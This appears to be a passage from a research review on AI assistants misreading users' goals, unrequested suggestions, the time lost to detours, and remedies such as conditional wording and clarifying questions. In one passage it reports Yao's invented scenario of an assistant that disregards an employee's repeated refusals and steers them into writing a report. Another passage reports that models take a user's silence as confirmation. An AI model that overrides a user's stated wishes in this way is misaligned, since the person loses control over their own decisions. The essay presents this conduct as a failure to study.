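Prahl and Van Swol found a clear case of aversion to automated advice, summarised in the International Communication Association's *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016). They asked people with no experience of hospital management to make 14 forecasts for scheduling operating rooms, with advice from either a computer system or an experienced person. People showed no general preference for either adviser until the seventh forecast, when the advice was bad. They then quickly abandoned the computer but were much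 more forgiving of the human.

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues fits this pattern. The advisers were a language model, GPT-5, and other participants, who had to defend whichever answer they were given. Everyone being advised got feedback. Among those whose adviser was right half the time, GPT-5 persuaded 74% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, but only 55% in the fifth. For human advisers, the share fell from 50% to 45%. People seem to have expected more of the language model and then lowered their opinion of it more when it made mistakes.

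(The human advisers were amateurs, and some of them defended correct answers with nonsense, such as the claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. An expert might have had a better start and more to lose.)

Whether people can see the machine's mistakes therefore explains much of the apparent conflict. People who have seen no errors tend to be willing to follow the advice at first, and those who see an error tend to rely on it less. This can't be the whole explanation, since 61% of participants in the first experiment kept following an assistant even though they could see its terrible record. They had little idea of the answer themselves, so they may have felt they had nothing better to go on. Someone stuck in a spreadsheet is often in the same position.

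### A suggestion that works, but for another task

The feedback in these experiments was unusually good. It was immediate, came from a source participants had every reason to believe, and addressed the exact question they had asked. A user who tries a suggestion in Excel also gets feedback, but mostly about whether the instructions work.

Suppose a user wants to add June's sales to a chart and gets a tip about changing its colours. They follow the steps and the colours change. To use invented numbers, say they first thought there was a 50% chance that the tip suited their task, and that such instructions work 95% of the time when they suit the task and 90% of the time when they don't. Seeing the steps work should then raise their estimate only to about 51%. The result is almost no evidence about whether the tip suits the task, because the steps usually change the colours whatever the user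 wanted to do.

Checking whether June's sales have appeared is far more informative. Suppose they would appear 90% of the time after a suitable tip and 5% of the time after an unsuitable one. If they are missing, the estimated chance that the tip was suitable should fall from 50% to about 10%. Both checks take a few seconds, but the user will easily notice the new colours and has to think of checking the sales. In a longer procedure, the equivalent of the sales check may not be possible until the end.

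A user who counts every working step as a success could also overrate the assistant. After four tips on colours and borders that all worked as described, the assistant would look like the always-right adviser in the experiments, and the user might follow the fifth tip more readily. None of these studies tested this. If it happens, people will quickly lose patience with an assistant that names a menu item that doesn't exist, but will keep following one that has misunderstood their task for much longer.

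### Users who trust their own judgement

Some users don't defer to an assistant. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), 529 people played a game in which three diners repeatedly split a restaurant bill. In each round, the player chose between a cheap hotdog and an expensive lobster. An adviser called the Dining Guru recommended a dish whenever the player moved the mouse over it, and the researchers varied how many mistakes it made and whether it explained its advice.

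Players who said they knew this kind of game well reported more trust in the Guru but followed it less. Explanations persuaded only players who reported very little familiarity. Among more confident players, explanations led to automation bias, so designers can't assume that giving reasons will make these players more careful.

Confidence protects users only to the extent that it is justified, and Schaffer and colleagues measured expertise separately because people can misjudge their own. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Still, confidence protected right answers more than wrong ones. At 50% confidence, the model would persuade an estimated 82% or so of people, whether they had been right or wrong, but at 90% confidence it would persuade an estimated 60% of those who had been right and 77% of those who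 had been wrong. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, but those who liked to think hard were slightly harder to persuade.

### Assistants that commit too early

Users would have less to learn if assistants noticed their own mistakes. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the models disobeyed their instructions in 4% of conversations and conceded that the participant was right. Where the two had begun by disagreeing, only 8% of participants then ended up with the assistant's assigned answer, compared with 71% when it didn't concede. (Some of that gap probably comes from participants who argued so well that they would have kept their answer anyway.)

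In ordinary use, nobody tells the assistant to defend a wrong answer, but its own earlier replies can have a similar effect. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces that arrive one message at a time. One instruction is to work out how long a boy will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before he is ready. Another language model, playing the user, supplies the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages.

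All 15 models tested did worse when instructions were split across several messages, by 39% on average. The wording wasn't the main problem, because the models kept about 95% of their original performance when the same pieces arrived as a list in one message. With split instructions, the models' best attempts were only about 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same instruction more than doubled, so a user's result depended heavily on luck.

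Much of that luck may depend on when the model first proposes a full solution. On programming and mathematics tasks, conversations in which it did so in the first fifth of the exchange scored 30.9 out of 100, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. A model that answers the snowball question at once has to make up a target and a rate, and these invented figures then stay in the conversation alongside the real ones. Laban and Hayashi found signs of such leftover material even in successful conversations, where correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction.

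This comparison can't prove that early answers cause failure, because the problems that lead a model to answer early may also be harder to solve. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the influence of earlier replies more directly. They took finished conversations, replaced everything the assistant had said before its last reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

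The 51% rescue rate overstates the benefit, because some of those conversations would have succeeded on a second try anyway. The net gain was 108 successes in 1,924 conversations, or about six percentage points. Removing the assistant's earlier replies helped on tasks that involved calling other software but hurt on programming tasks, where a model's earlier code is often worth keeping. An assistant's earlier replies can therefore cause it to stay wrong, but they account for only part of the loss.

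### Newer models

Newer models still have the problem, though they show some improvement. Laban's team repeated their tests on models from GPT-5 onwards and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python tasks improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the two newest models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, lost 0.14 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the three older or smaller models lost between 0.19 and 0.22.

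In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss for GPT-5.2, whose average score over four tasks fell from about 91% with complete instructions to 48.5% when the instructions were split across turns. They argue that bigger models and better training alone can't fix this, because the user's messages leave out information that the model needs.

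That argument seems to conflict with the design of the test, in which the user has supplied every piece of information by the end, so a model that waited would have all it needed. *Found in Conversation* (2026) supports this more hopeful view, reporting from experiments with five models that training can largely close the gap, partly by teaching models to hold back their answer until the instruction is complete. However, real users may never supply the missing detail, and then the assistant has to ask for it or guess.

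### Taking silence for agreement

Liu and colleagues also describe false confirmation in conversation. Suppose the assistant has wrongly assumed a target of 100 snowballs, and the user's next message says only that he makes 20 an hour. The user has neither accepted the assumption nor objected to it, but according to Liu and colleagues, models often treat such a message as confirmation and build on the mistake.

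They assert this without measuring it, but their proposed remedy gives it some indirect support. They put a second model between the user and the assistant to rewrite the whole conversation as one clear request. One of the rules it could learn from past failures was to assume that users are dissatisfied with a solution unless they explicitly approve it. With the second model, GPT-5.2's average rose from 48.5% to 72.6%. The rewriting also changed much else, so the gain can't be credited to this rule.

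The Excel experts treated a user's actions as agreement with their guess, and these models may treat a user's silence the same way. In neither case has the user said that the guess was right. Unlike the Excel subjects, however, the simulated users in these tests hold the complete instruction throughout and keep revealing it piece by piece, whatever the assistant suggests. They can't leave their task to try new chart colours, so the tests can show an assistant getting lost but not a user following it.

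Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, proposes a mechanism that involves both the user and the assistant. Each reply contains the assistant's inferences about the user, which stay in the conversation and inform its next inferences. Over time, the replies depend more on these earlier inferences and less on what the user has just written.

Yao illustrates this with an invented scene in which an exhausted employee tells an assistant that they don't want to write a report that night. The assistant has already inferred that the employee fears losing their job, so it treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write the report. It even points out that the employee is still chatting. The employee finally gives in, finishes the report in half an hour, feels rather proud and trusts the assistant more than before. Yao offers no data on how often anything like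 this happens. The advice may have been good, which would make it even harder for the employee to notice that the assistant had stopped responding to what they said.

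## Unsolicited help at work: time saved and time lost

Someone who follows a wrong suggestion at work can lose time reading it, carrying it out, noticing that it doesn't suit their task, and getting back to where they were. Researchers have mostly measured either the reading or the length of the whole job, so the time lost in the other three steps is hard to see.

### The four parts of the cost

The user who wants to add June's sales to a chart might get a tip about changing its colours. In the earlier calculation of the advice threshold, everyone spends 20 seconds reading a wrong tip, and the 40% of users who follow it lose another 300 seconds. Those 300 seconds might break down as follows (these figures are also invented).

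| Part | What the user is doing | Seconds for a user who follows the tip | Average over everyone who gets the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reading the tip and deciding whether to try it | 20 | 20 |
| Pursuing | Finding the colour settings and changing them | 100 | 40 |
| Noticing | Trying more colours before realising that June is still missing | 120 | 48 |
| Returning | Restoring the old colours and finding the sales figures again | 80 | 32 |

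Users lose an average of 140 seconds, but a study that timed only the reading would count just 20. The time users take to notice a problem probably varies most, because it depends on whether anything in the result looks wrong to them.

### Getting back to the task

The best evidence on the last part comes from research on interruptions. For *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks, recording which windows they used and when e-mail and instant-message alerts arrived.

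People switched to the mail program within 15 seconds of 41% of e-mail alerts, and to the messaging program within 15 seconds of 71% of message alerts. They then spent an average of 8 to 9.5 minutes on the message and whatever else they opened before going back to any of the programs they had left. Settling back into the suspended work took another 11 to 16.5 minutes on average. Very long absences pull these averages up. After 27% of the alerts, people took more than two hours to resume work in the window they had been using.

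A wrong tip wouldn't necessarily take up this much time. The employees were handling real messages, often as part of their job, and the study didn't compare these days with days without alerts. Everyone interviewed said they also habitually stopped work to check their mail without an alert. People may also make up some of the lost time. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper about a display for voice assistants, cites research in which people finished interrupted work faster, but with more stress and effort.

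In some ways, though, it may be harder to return from a detour than from an e-mail. Someone who opens an e-mail knows they have left their task, and the employees often finished a paragraph first. The employees also went back sooner to windows they could still see, which suggests that a visible window reminded them to return. A user who is changing chart colours can see the chart the whole time, but it won't remind them to go back if they think they are still working on their task.

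The detour also leaves changes behind. Some of the employees pressed "undo" repeatedly to remind themselves what they had last been doing. After a detour in the same program, the first several steps they undid would be from the detour.

The time it takes to return to a task after an interruption depends on the work and on when the interruption comes. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for programmers fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes for those working on security or the overall design of a program. Interruptions between subtasks do less harm than interruptions in the middle of one, according to the research summarised in *Counting the Wait* (2026). Good timing can therefore make any suggestion less disruptive, right or wrong, but it does little to help a user who then follows a wrong one.

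### Three versions of a programming assistant

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested unrequested help with 18 programmers. Each programmer wrote three small Python programs, such as an event scheduler or a budget tracker, using a different version of a GPT-4-based assistant for each. The first version responded mainly to requests. The second also sent messages or edited the code unasked when the programmer ran the program, finished a block of code, wrote a comment or stopped typing. The third did the same but showed its activity with its own cursor and a small status bubble, and could attach conversations to particular lines of code.

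| Version | Average time to interpret a response | Sense of disruption (1 to 7) | Awareness of what the assistant was doing (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | 34.5 seconds | 1.56 | 6.56 |
| Proactive | 19.8 seconds | 4.61 | 4.17 |
| Proactive, with visible activity | 18.7 seconds | 3.78 | 5.44 |

Both proactive versions cut the time people needed to understand each response and work it into their code, but made the work feel much more disrupted. Showing the assistant's activity seems to have reduced the disruption, and eight participants said it helped them follow what the assistant was doing, but the difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant. The third version also added the attached conversations, so any improvement can't be attributed to the cursor and status bubble alone.

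People saved time on each response, but they took just under 17 minutes on average to finish a program, with no significant difference between versions. One possible reason is that the proactive versions gave them more responses to deal with. People may also have read less carefully. Half of them came to rely on the assistant to write the code while they watched and reviewed, and one noticed "paying less attention to what exactly was being written".

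The two proactive versions intervened 398 times. Participants used the help or replied to it 212 times, and ignored or missed it 138 times. The other 48 interventions were disruptions, which Pu and colleagues define as cases where someone stopped to deal with the assistant's action, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed it.

This definition covers only mistakes that people noticed. If a programmer accepted an unsuitable change and spent five minutes building on it, the researchers would have counted the change as successful engagement. The 12% rate of disruption is therefore not the rate of wrong guesses. The paper also doesn't report separately how long the disruptions lasted.

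Many of the wrong guesses came from ambiguous actions, as in Excel. The assistant treated comments in the code as instructions, though one participant wrote them as "helpful little notes for myself". Others selected a few lines just to focus on them, and the assistant took this as a cue to help. It also took a long pause as a sign that the programmer had attention to spare, but participants said they were usually thinking hard during these pauses.

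The assistant had better evidence when a programmer ran the program, because it had access to the resulting error. Disruptions were correspondingly rare during debugging. The researchers counted four, compared with 18 while people wrote code they had already planned.

### A working week with unrequested suggestions

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied professional programmers doing their normal jobs. They added unrequested suggestions about code quality to the AI assistant in Fleet, a code editor from JetBrains, where two of the researchers work. Fifteen developers completed the study, which required five days of use in May and early June 2025. The assistant offered 229 suggestions, which developers could open, dismiss or ignore.

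Timing strongly affected how developers responded to offers of help. They opened 52% of the 155 offers that came just after they had committed their code (saved a finished set of changes to the project's history). They opened 46% of the 35 offers prompted by a vague request to the AI, dismissed 23% and ignored 31%. Offers were least welcome after a developer had rejected an edit by the AI. Developers opened 31% of those 39 offers and dismissed 62%, and one developer said the offers felt "like advertisement".

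With that last trigger, the assistant took a rejection as a sign that the developer still wanted help, a mistake that a program like Lumière could also make. The developers limited the harm by dismissing most of these offers. But the figures measure only whether people opened an offer, and a welcome offer can still lead to bad advice. Only 27% of the developers rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable, although 66% thought the proactive suggestions helped them finish tasks more quickly.

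Kuo and colleagues also report that developers took an average of 45 seconds to interpret a suggestion in conversations the assistant had started, compared with 101 seconds in conversations they had started themselves. The timing ran from when a piece of code appeared to when the developer clicked "Accept" or "Copy", so it leaves out suggestions that developers read and rejected. It also leaves out the time they spent dealing with wrong suggestions after accepting them. One developer described copying a suggestion by hand, undoing the changes it had made to the file, and pasting it back in the right place, none of which would count towards the 45 seconds.

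Differences in the suggestions themselves could explain much of the gap. Example code, which a developer has to adapt, made up 42% of the suggestions in conversations that developers started and 15% in the others, where ready-made changes were more common. The gap's statistical significance is also doubtful, because the researchers drew 33 of the 50 developer-started conversations at random to match the size of the other group, then used a test meant for paired measurements.

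### Waiting to be helped

An assistant can slow people down even when it shows them nothing. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), 32 people answered general-knowledge questions while a program used mouse movements and the skin's electrical activity to estimate when they were struggling. One version offered an explanation at those moments, a second deliberately mistimed its offers, and a third timed them at random.

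People accepted 68% of well-timed offers, compared with 39% of mistimed offers and 44% of random ones. They also got more answers right with well-timed offers (62%) than with mistimed (51%) or random ones (55%). But some had come to expect help. When it didn't appear, one "kept waiting for it" and another was frustrated. A third found one version relaxing because "I knew the AI would help me anyway".

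Liu and colleagues did not measure how long people waited for help. People took an average of 17.7 minutes with well-timed offers, 18.4 with mistimed ones and 14.6 with random ones, but times varied so much that these differences could be chance. The researchers suggest that timely help may increase trust, which could make people rely on the help more. If so, people could lose more time waiting when an assistant that usually guesses well offers nothing. A log of suggestions would not show this lost time, because it falls between suggestions.

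### The METR trials

A trial that times the whole job includes all the time lost, even if no one can tell the separate losses apart. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Most of those who used it worked with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the Claude models of early 2025.

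The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

Newer tools have probably reversed the slowdown. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 and estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. The intervals were wide, from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

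These figures probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that would have gained most were often missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for that reason. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some people worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their time hard to record. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

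In October 2026 an independent researcher, Lijo, reanalysed the first trial in *Counting the Bandages* (2026). The 19% figure is the proportional change on a typical task. Measured by total hours, the slowdown is 24%. With a statistical method better suited to only 16 developers, the interval around the 19% figure runs from −0.2% to 41.6%, so it barely includes zero.

The data provide even less information about individual tasks, because developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it. Nobody knows how long the same task would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks. An average slowdown could therefore come from small delays on most tasks, or from long delays on a few while many others went well.

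Neither trial isolates wrong guesses about what a developer wanted, let alone loops in which following a wrong guess confirms it. The developers asked for most of the AI's help. In the first trial, they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. But a developer can reject code for being badly written even when it does the right job, and good code takes time to review too. Becker and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to how well the developers already knew their projects, which were large and full of unwritten conventions.

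### When missing the mistake looks faster

Measuring time alone can also make a wrong suggestion seem less harmful when nobody notices the mistake. If the chart user sends off a chart with new colours and no June sales, they spend no time noticing the mistake or returning to the task, but the reader who later finds the gap has to deal with it.

Lijo therefore argues that studies should report the extra errors that get through alongside the minutes saved:

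net saving per task = minutes saved − (extra errors per task × minutes to deal with each error)

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

He applies this to an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who deliberately chose a problem that GPT-4 handled badly and gave it to consultants. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% were right. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. On these figures, the AI was worth using only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

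METR's totals include the time developers spent making changes after a colleague reviewed their work. These changes took an average of 14.9 minutes on tasks with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The totals leave out mistakes that both the developer and the reviewer missed, although reviewing standards in these projects were high.

### Feeling faster than the clock

The METR developers misjudged the difference AI made, but they had a reasonable idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

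In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on much simpler tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medalist. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, while others did them.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
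| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

On the easier half of the tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower. Writing the request took longer on average than waiting for the answer and reading it, even though 41% of the requests were copied straight from the instructions.

Experience with AI didn't correct the mistake in a further experiment. People who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, while people who had started without it chose it for 27.7%. The first group was also less likely to agree that the later tasks would be faster to do alone. Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which using AI leads people to overrate the time it saves and then use it more. Unlike the loop in the Excel study, this one doesn't require the AI to misunderstand anyone, but it could keep people coming back to an assistant that misunderstands them.

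One explanation is that people confuse saving effort with saving time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) points out that a slow task can still feel effortless when the user only has to write a request and wait. The people in the experiments by Yu and colleagues did report less effort with AI when they were assigned to use it. Following a tip may also feel easier because it spares a stuck user from deciding what to do next. Five minutes of following clear instructions could then feel shorter than five minutes of searching the menus, even if neither adds June's sales to the chart.

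A user may therefore not notice a detour that wasted time, or lower their opinion of the assistant that caused it. This is an inference, because both studies asked about the overall effect of AI rather than about any particular detour. Iqbal and Horvitz provide more direct evidence. They concluded that the Microsoft employees were largely unaware of how long they spent on other things after answering an alert, but they based this on interviews and didn't compare anyone's estimate with the log.

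Feelings can also mislead in the other direction. The programmers tested by Pu's team felt far more disrupted by the proactive assistants, yet the researchers found no difference in how long they took. Asking users whether an assistant interrupts them is a reasonable way to measure annoyance but not lost time.

### Timing a detour

Researchers don't seem to have timed detours from when a user takes up a wrong suggestion to when they resume their own task. The recorded sessions of beginner programmers show detours in detail, but the completion times also include the time students spent on other difficulties.

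A newer measure, the offloading score, would miss the problem. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (*Offloading Score*, 2026) record the steps someone takes with an AI tool and estimate how many steps an average person would have needed to reach the same subgoals without it. The score is the share of steps saved. In a test with 40 developers, it was higher for those with one hour to finish a task than for those with four (0.45 against 0.31), as the researchers had expected.

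The score compares the steps a person took with the steps the same subgoals would have taken without help. If someone wants to add June's sales but a tip leads them to change a chart's colours in two steps, and doing this unaided would take five, the score counts three steps saved, even though they would not have changed the colours without the tip.

METR's screen recordings show that finer timing is possible. The researchers labelled what developers were doing to within about ten seconds, using 27 detailed categories. To time detours this way, they would also need to know each developer's goal and mark when work on a suggestion stopped serving it. Withholding some suggestions at random, as in the earlier chart example, would then show how much of the detour time the suggestions had caused.

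## Conditional advice, small steps and questions as remedies

Users can take several minutes to notice a detour, so most remedies are meant to show them sooner that the guess was wrong, or to get the guess right before any advice is given. Through practice, the experts in the Excel study learned to use two of these remedies, conditional wording and small steps. Researchers have since tested small steps, expressions of doubt and clarifying questions, though rarely with tips that users hadn't asked for.

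### Saying what the advice is for

Conditional advice should break the second link of the loop, where the user acts on the wrong guess. Here are three wordings of one wrong tip for the user who wants to add June's sales to a chart.

| Wording | The tip |
|---|---|
| Assertive | Click the chart, open Chart Design and choose Change Colors. |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, but try clicking the chart, opening Chart Design and choosing Change Colors. |
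| Conditional | If you want the bars in different colours, click the chart, open Chart Design and choose Change Colors. |

The user learns from the hedged version that the tip may be wrong, but not in what way. A cautious user might check that the Change Colors button exists, find that it does, and carry on. The conditional version lets the user compare "different colours" with what they want and reject the tip without touching the chart.

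Conditional wording could greatly reduce the harm from wrong tips. In the earlier calculation, 40% of the users who got a wrong tip followed it, which put the advice threshold at 70%. If conditional wording cut that share to 10%, the average loss from a wrong tip would fall from 140 seconds to 50, and the threshold would fall to about 45%.

Following the tip would also become better evidence that the guess was right, which weakens the third link. In the earlier example, a followed tip only doubled the odds, because 40% of the users with other goals followed it too. If just 10% of them did, the odds would rise eightfold. A program that ignored the influence of its own tips would multiply the odds by 12, which is still too much but a much smaller error than in the earlier example.

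These benefits depend on whether the condition describes a result the user can recognise. Someone who wants to add June's sales might still follow advice that begins "If you want to format the data series", because sales figures are data.

Direct tests of if-then wording are hard to find. Horvitz and colleagues report only that the experts came to use it, and the text-editor experiments did not compare their "To X press Y" tips with any other wording. The 10% above is therefore a guess about what good wording might achieve.

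### Expressing doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedged wording in *I'm Not Sure, But* by asking 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which answered half the questions wrongly. For two of these groups, the researchers added an expression of doubt to a random half of the answers. Everyone could also search the web.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
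|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |

(The group without AI answers sometimes reached the same answer on their own.)

When the system expressed doubt in the first person, users agreed with it significantly less and were significantly more accurate, while the smaller effects of impersonal doubt could be due to chance. People who saw first-person doubt also rated their willingness to use the system lower, at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no doubt.

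An exploratory analysis suggests that the hedges did more good than harm. Within the first-person group, when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 52.0% of the time if it had hedged and 43.6% if it hadn't, though they still went along with 48% of the hedged wrong answers. When the AI was right, hedging reduced their accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.2%.

Hedging probably works better for medical facts than it would for a misguided spreadsheet tip. Some participants said the hedges prompted them to follow the links or do their own search, which could show them that the answer was wrong. If the chart user searched for how to change the colour of the bars, they would only find that the instructions were correct.

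### Offering more than one guess

A system can also state several guesses at once, each with its own advice. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small language model to do this. One example is a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, so the model gives both interpretations, each with a matching database query.

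The training used two rewards. One was higher when the model covered more of the valid answers to an ambiguous request, and the other was lower when it added unnecessary answers to a clear one. Without the second reward, a model could score well by listing every reading it could generate and leaving the user to sort them out. Saparina and Lapata expect at most five interpretations, and suggest that a clarifying question may work better when there are more. *CondAmbigQA* (2025), a test set of ambiguous questions, uses a similar format in which the model lists the preconditions of each answer before giving it.

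Listing several guesses is close to conditional advice, with the added advantage that the second or third guess may be right. A tip that covered both new colours and new figures would have helped the chart user at once. People who evaluated the model's output confirmed that its interpretations were meaningful and explained the answers, but this doesn't show that a stuck user would pick the right one. If the list leaves out the user's real goal, they may settle for whichever item looks closest.

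### Small steps

Giving advice one step at a time should limit the fourth link, the time lost. If a wrong tip has five steps of one minute each, a user who sees after the second step that the tip doesn't fit their problem has lost two minutes instead of five.

The saving depends on which step reveals the goal. In recent versions of Excel, a user can add data to a chart or change its colours by first clicking the chart and opening the Chart Design tab. The third step is Select Data for adding data and Change Colors for changing colours. Someone adding June's sales could complete the first two steps of the colour tip without any sign that it was the wrong tip, and the program couldn't tell from those steps which goal the user had.

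Giving the steps one at a time can make matters worse. A user who reads the whole tip sees "Change Colors" before doing anything, while a user who is first shown only "Click the chart" doesn't see it until the third step. Step-by-step advice therefore works best if it begins with a condition or shows the later steps in advance.

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of an assistant that writes code to analyse data. A chat version tried to solve the whole task at once. A stepwise version stopped after each step to show its assumptions and code, which the user could edit. A third, "phasewise" version let the user edit the assumptions for the whole task, then the plan, then the code.

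Eighteen people who regularly analysed data did two tasks with each version. The researchers chose tasks that the assistant always got wrong without help. For example, when asked to find the best-rated Nivea products, it overlooked the company's sub-brands. If a participant declared a faulty result finished, a researcher gave them a hint.

| Version | Average time | Hints needed | Tasks not completed (of 36) |
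|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | about 9 minutes | 13 | 1 |
| Stepwise | about 10 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| Phasewise | about 11 minutes | 10 | 2 |

The differences in time and hints were not statistically significant, and too few people failed to finish for a useful comparison. But people felt more in control with the stepwise and phasewise versions, and found the work easier to check and correct. Kazemitabaar and colleagues point out that this is perceived control, and that someone still needs to measure actual control.

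All three versions stated their assumptions, yet people accepted faulty results with each. Letting people edit the assumptions may help. One participant was more critical of assumptions they could change, but would "just go with it" in the chat version, where the assumptions were fixed.

### Whether easy steps build commitment

One objection to small steps is that each takes so little effort that the user never stops to reconsider the whole approach. After four successful steps, a fifth seems reasonable, and the user has already put in several minutes. The beginner programmers who kept repairing nearly finished solutions to the wrong problem had similar trouble.

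The data-analysis study offers some support. One participant felt "less need for validation" at the end because they had already inspected each step. That is reasonable if inspecting the steps would reveal any error, but every step may be correct even when the goal is wrong. Other participants complained that they couldn't see what the stepwise version would do next. Kazemitabaar and colleagues describe the risk as "premature commitment", where people choose a direction before they can see where it leads.

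None of this shows that people pursue a wrong goal for longer when they get small steps than when they get one long instruction. Researchers could test this by giving one group a wrong tip in small steps and another group the same tip as a single instruction, then recording when each person gave it up. A designer could have the system wait until the first step that distinguishes one goal from another, then ask whether the result is what the user wanted. Asking after "Click the chart" would only produce another yes, because that step fits several goals.

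### Steps compared with full automation

Small steps look much better when compared with an assistant that does the whole job badly. In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people tasks in Google Sheets and the design program Figma. One assistant tried to automate each request completely. The other gave illustrated steps and automated only the trivial ones, and only if the user chose.

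With the step-by-step assistant, people completed an average of 88.5% of the Sheets tasks and 55% of the Figma tasks. With the automatic one, they completed 35% and 20%, and nobody finished a whole task. They made 89 trial-and-error attempts with the step-by-step assistant and 192 with the automatic one. About three-quarters of those 192 involved undoing something the assistant had done wrong, such as colouring a whole sheet instead of the values above 40 in one column. One computer science professional described being "caught in a spiral" of bad decisions about what to ask for.

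The researchers had designed the automatic assistant to fail sometimes, as commercial products did at the time, and it struggled with requests that had several parts. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about an agent that usually gets such requests right. The step-by-step assistant also had pictures and let people correct its interpretation of their request before it acted, so its advantage can't be attributed to small steps alone.

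Despite these failures, six of the 20 participants preferred full automation. Most were male computer science professionals who wanted a result they could edit, and one older participant had little patience for experimenting. Some people found the steps too detailed for tasks they already knew. In a follow-up with ten people using Photoshop, a hidden researcher chose which step to show next, and the experienced users liked being able to skip what they had already done.

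*From Struggle to Success* (2026), a study of computer guidance for people who use screen readers, describes a participant who completed an Excel task through a coding agent without opening Excel. This saves effort, but the user skips the steps where they might have noticed a wrong goal. The paper argues that guided steps are still useful as a safeguard and a way to learn.

### What a question is worth

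A clarifying question addresses the first link, because the user's answer gives the system information about the goal that it would otherwise have to infer from clicks. The question also takes the user's time. The value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve what the system does next, and a question is worth asking if this value outweighs the time it takes.

Suppose the program has correctly identified that someone wants help with a chart, and estimates a 60% chance that they want to add figures and a 40% chance that they want new colours. As before, a correct tip saves 60 seconds and a wrong one wastes 140 on average.

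- If the program offers the tip about adding figures, the user loses an average of 20 seconds (0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 140).
- If it stays silent, the user neither gains nor loses.
- If it asks "New figures or new colours?", the user spends 10 seconds answering, then gets the right tip and gains 50 seconds overall.

Without asking, the program does best to stay silent, which gains nothing. Asking takes 10 seconds, but the answer lets the program save the user 60, for a net gain of 50. If the program were 95% sure, giving the tip at once would also save 50 seconds on average, so asking would bring no benefit. Above 95%, asking wastes time.

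Asking looks worse when the program doesn't know whether the user needs help at all. If only one in ten users who pause over a chart is stuck, the question saves an average of 6 seconds per user but takes 10 to answer. At least one in six would have to be stuck for the question to save as much time as it takes. The 10 seconds don't include the time lost when the question breaks a user's concentration, which can be much longer than the time it takes to answer.

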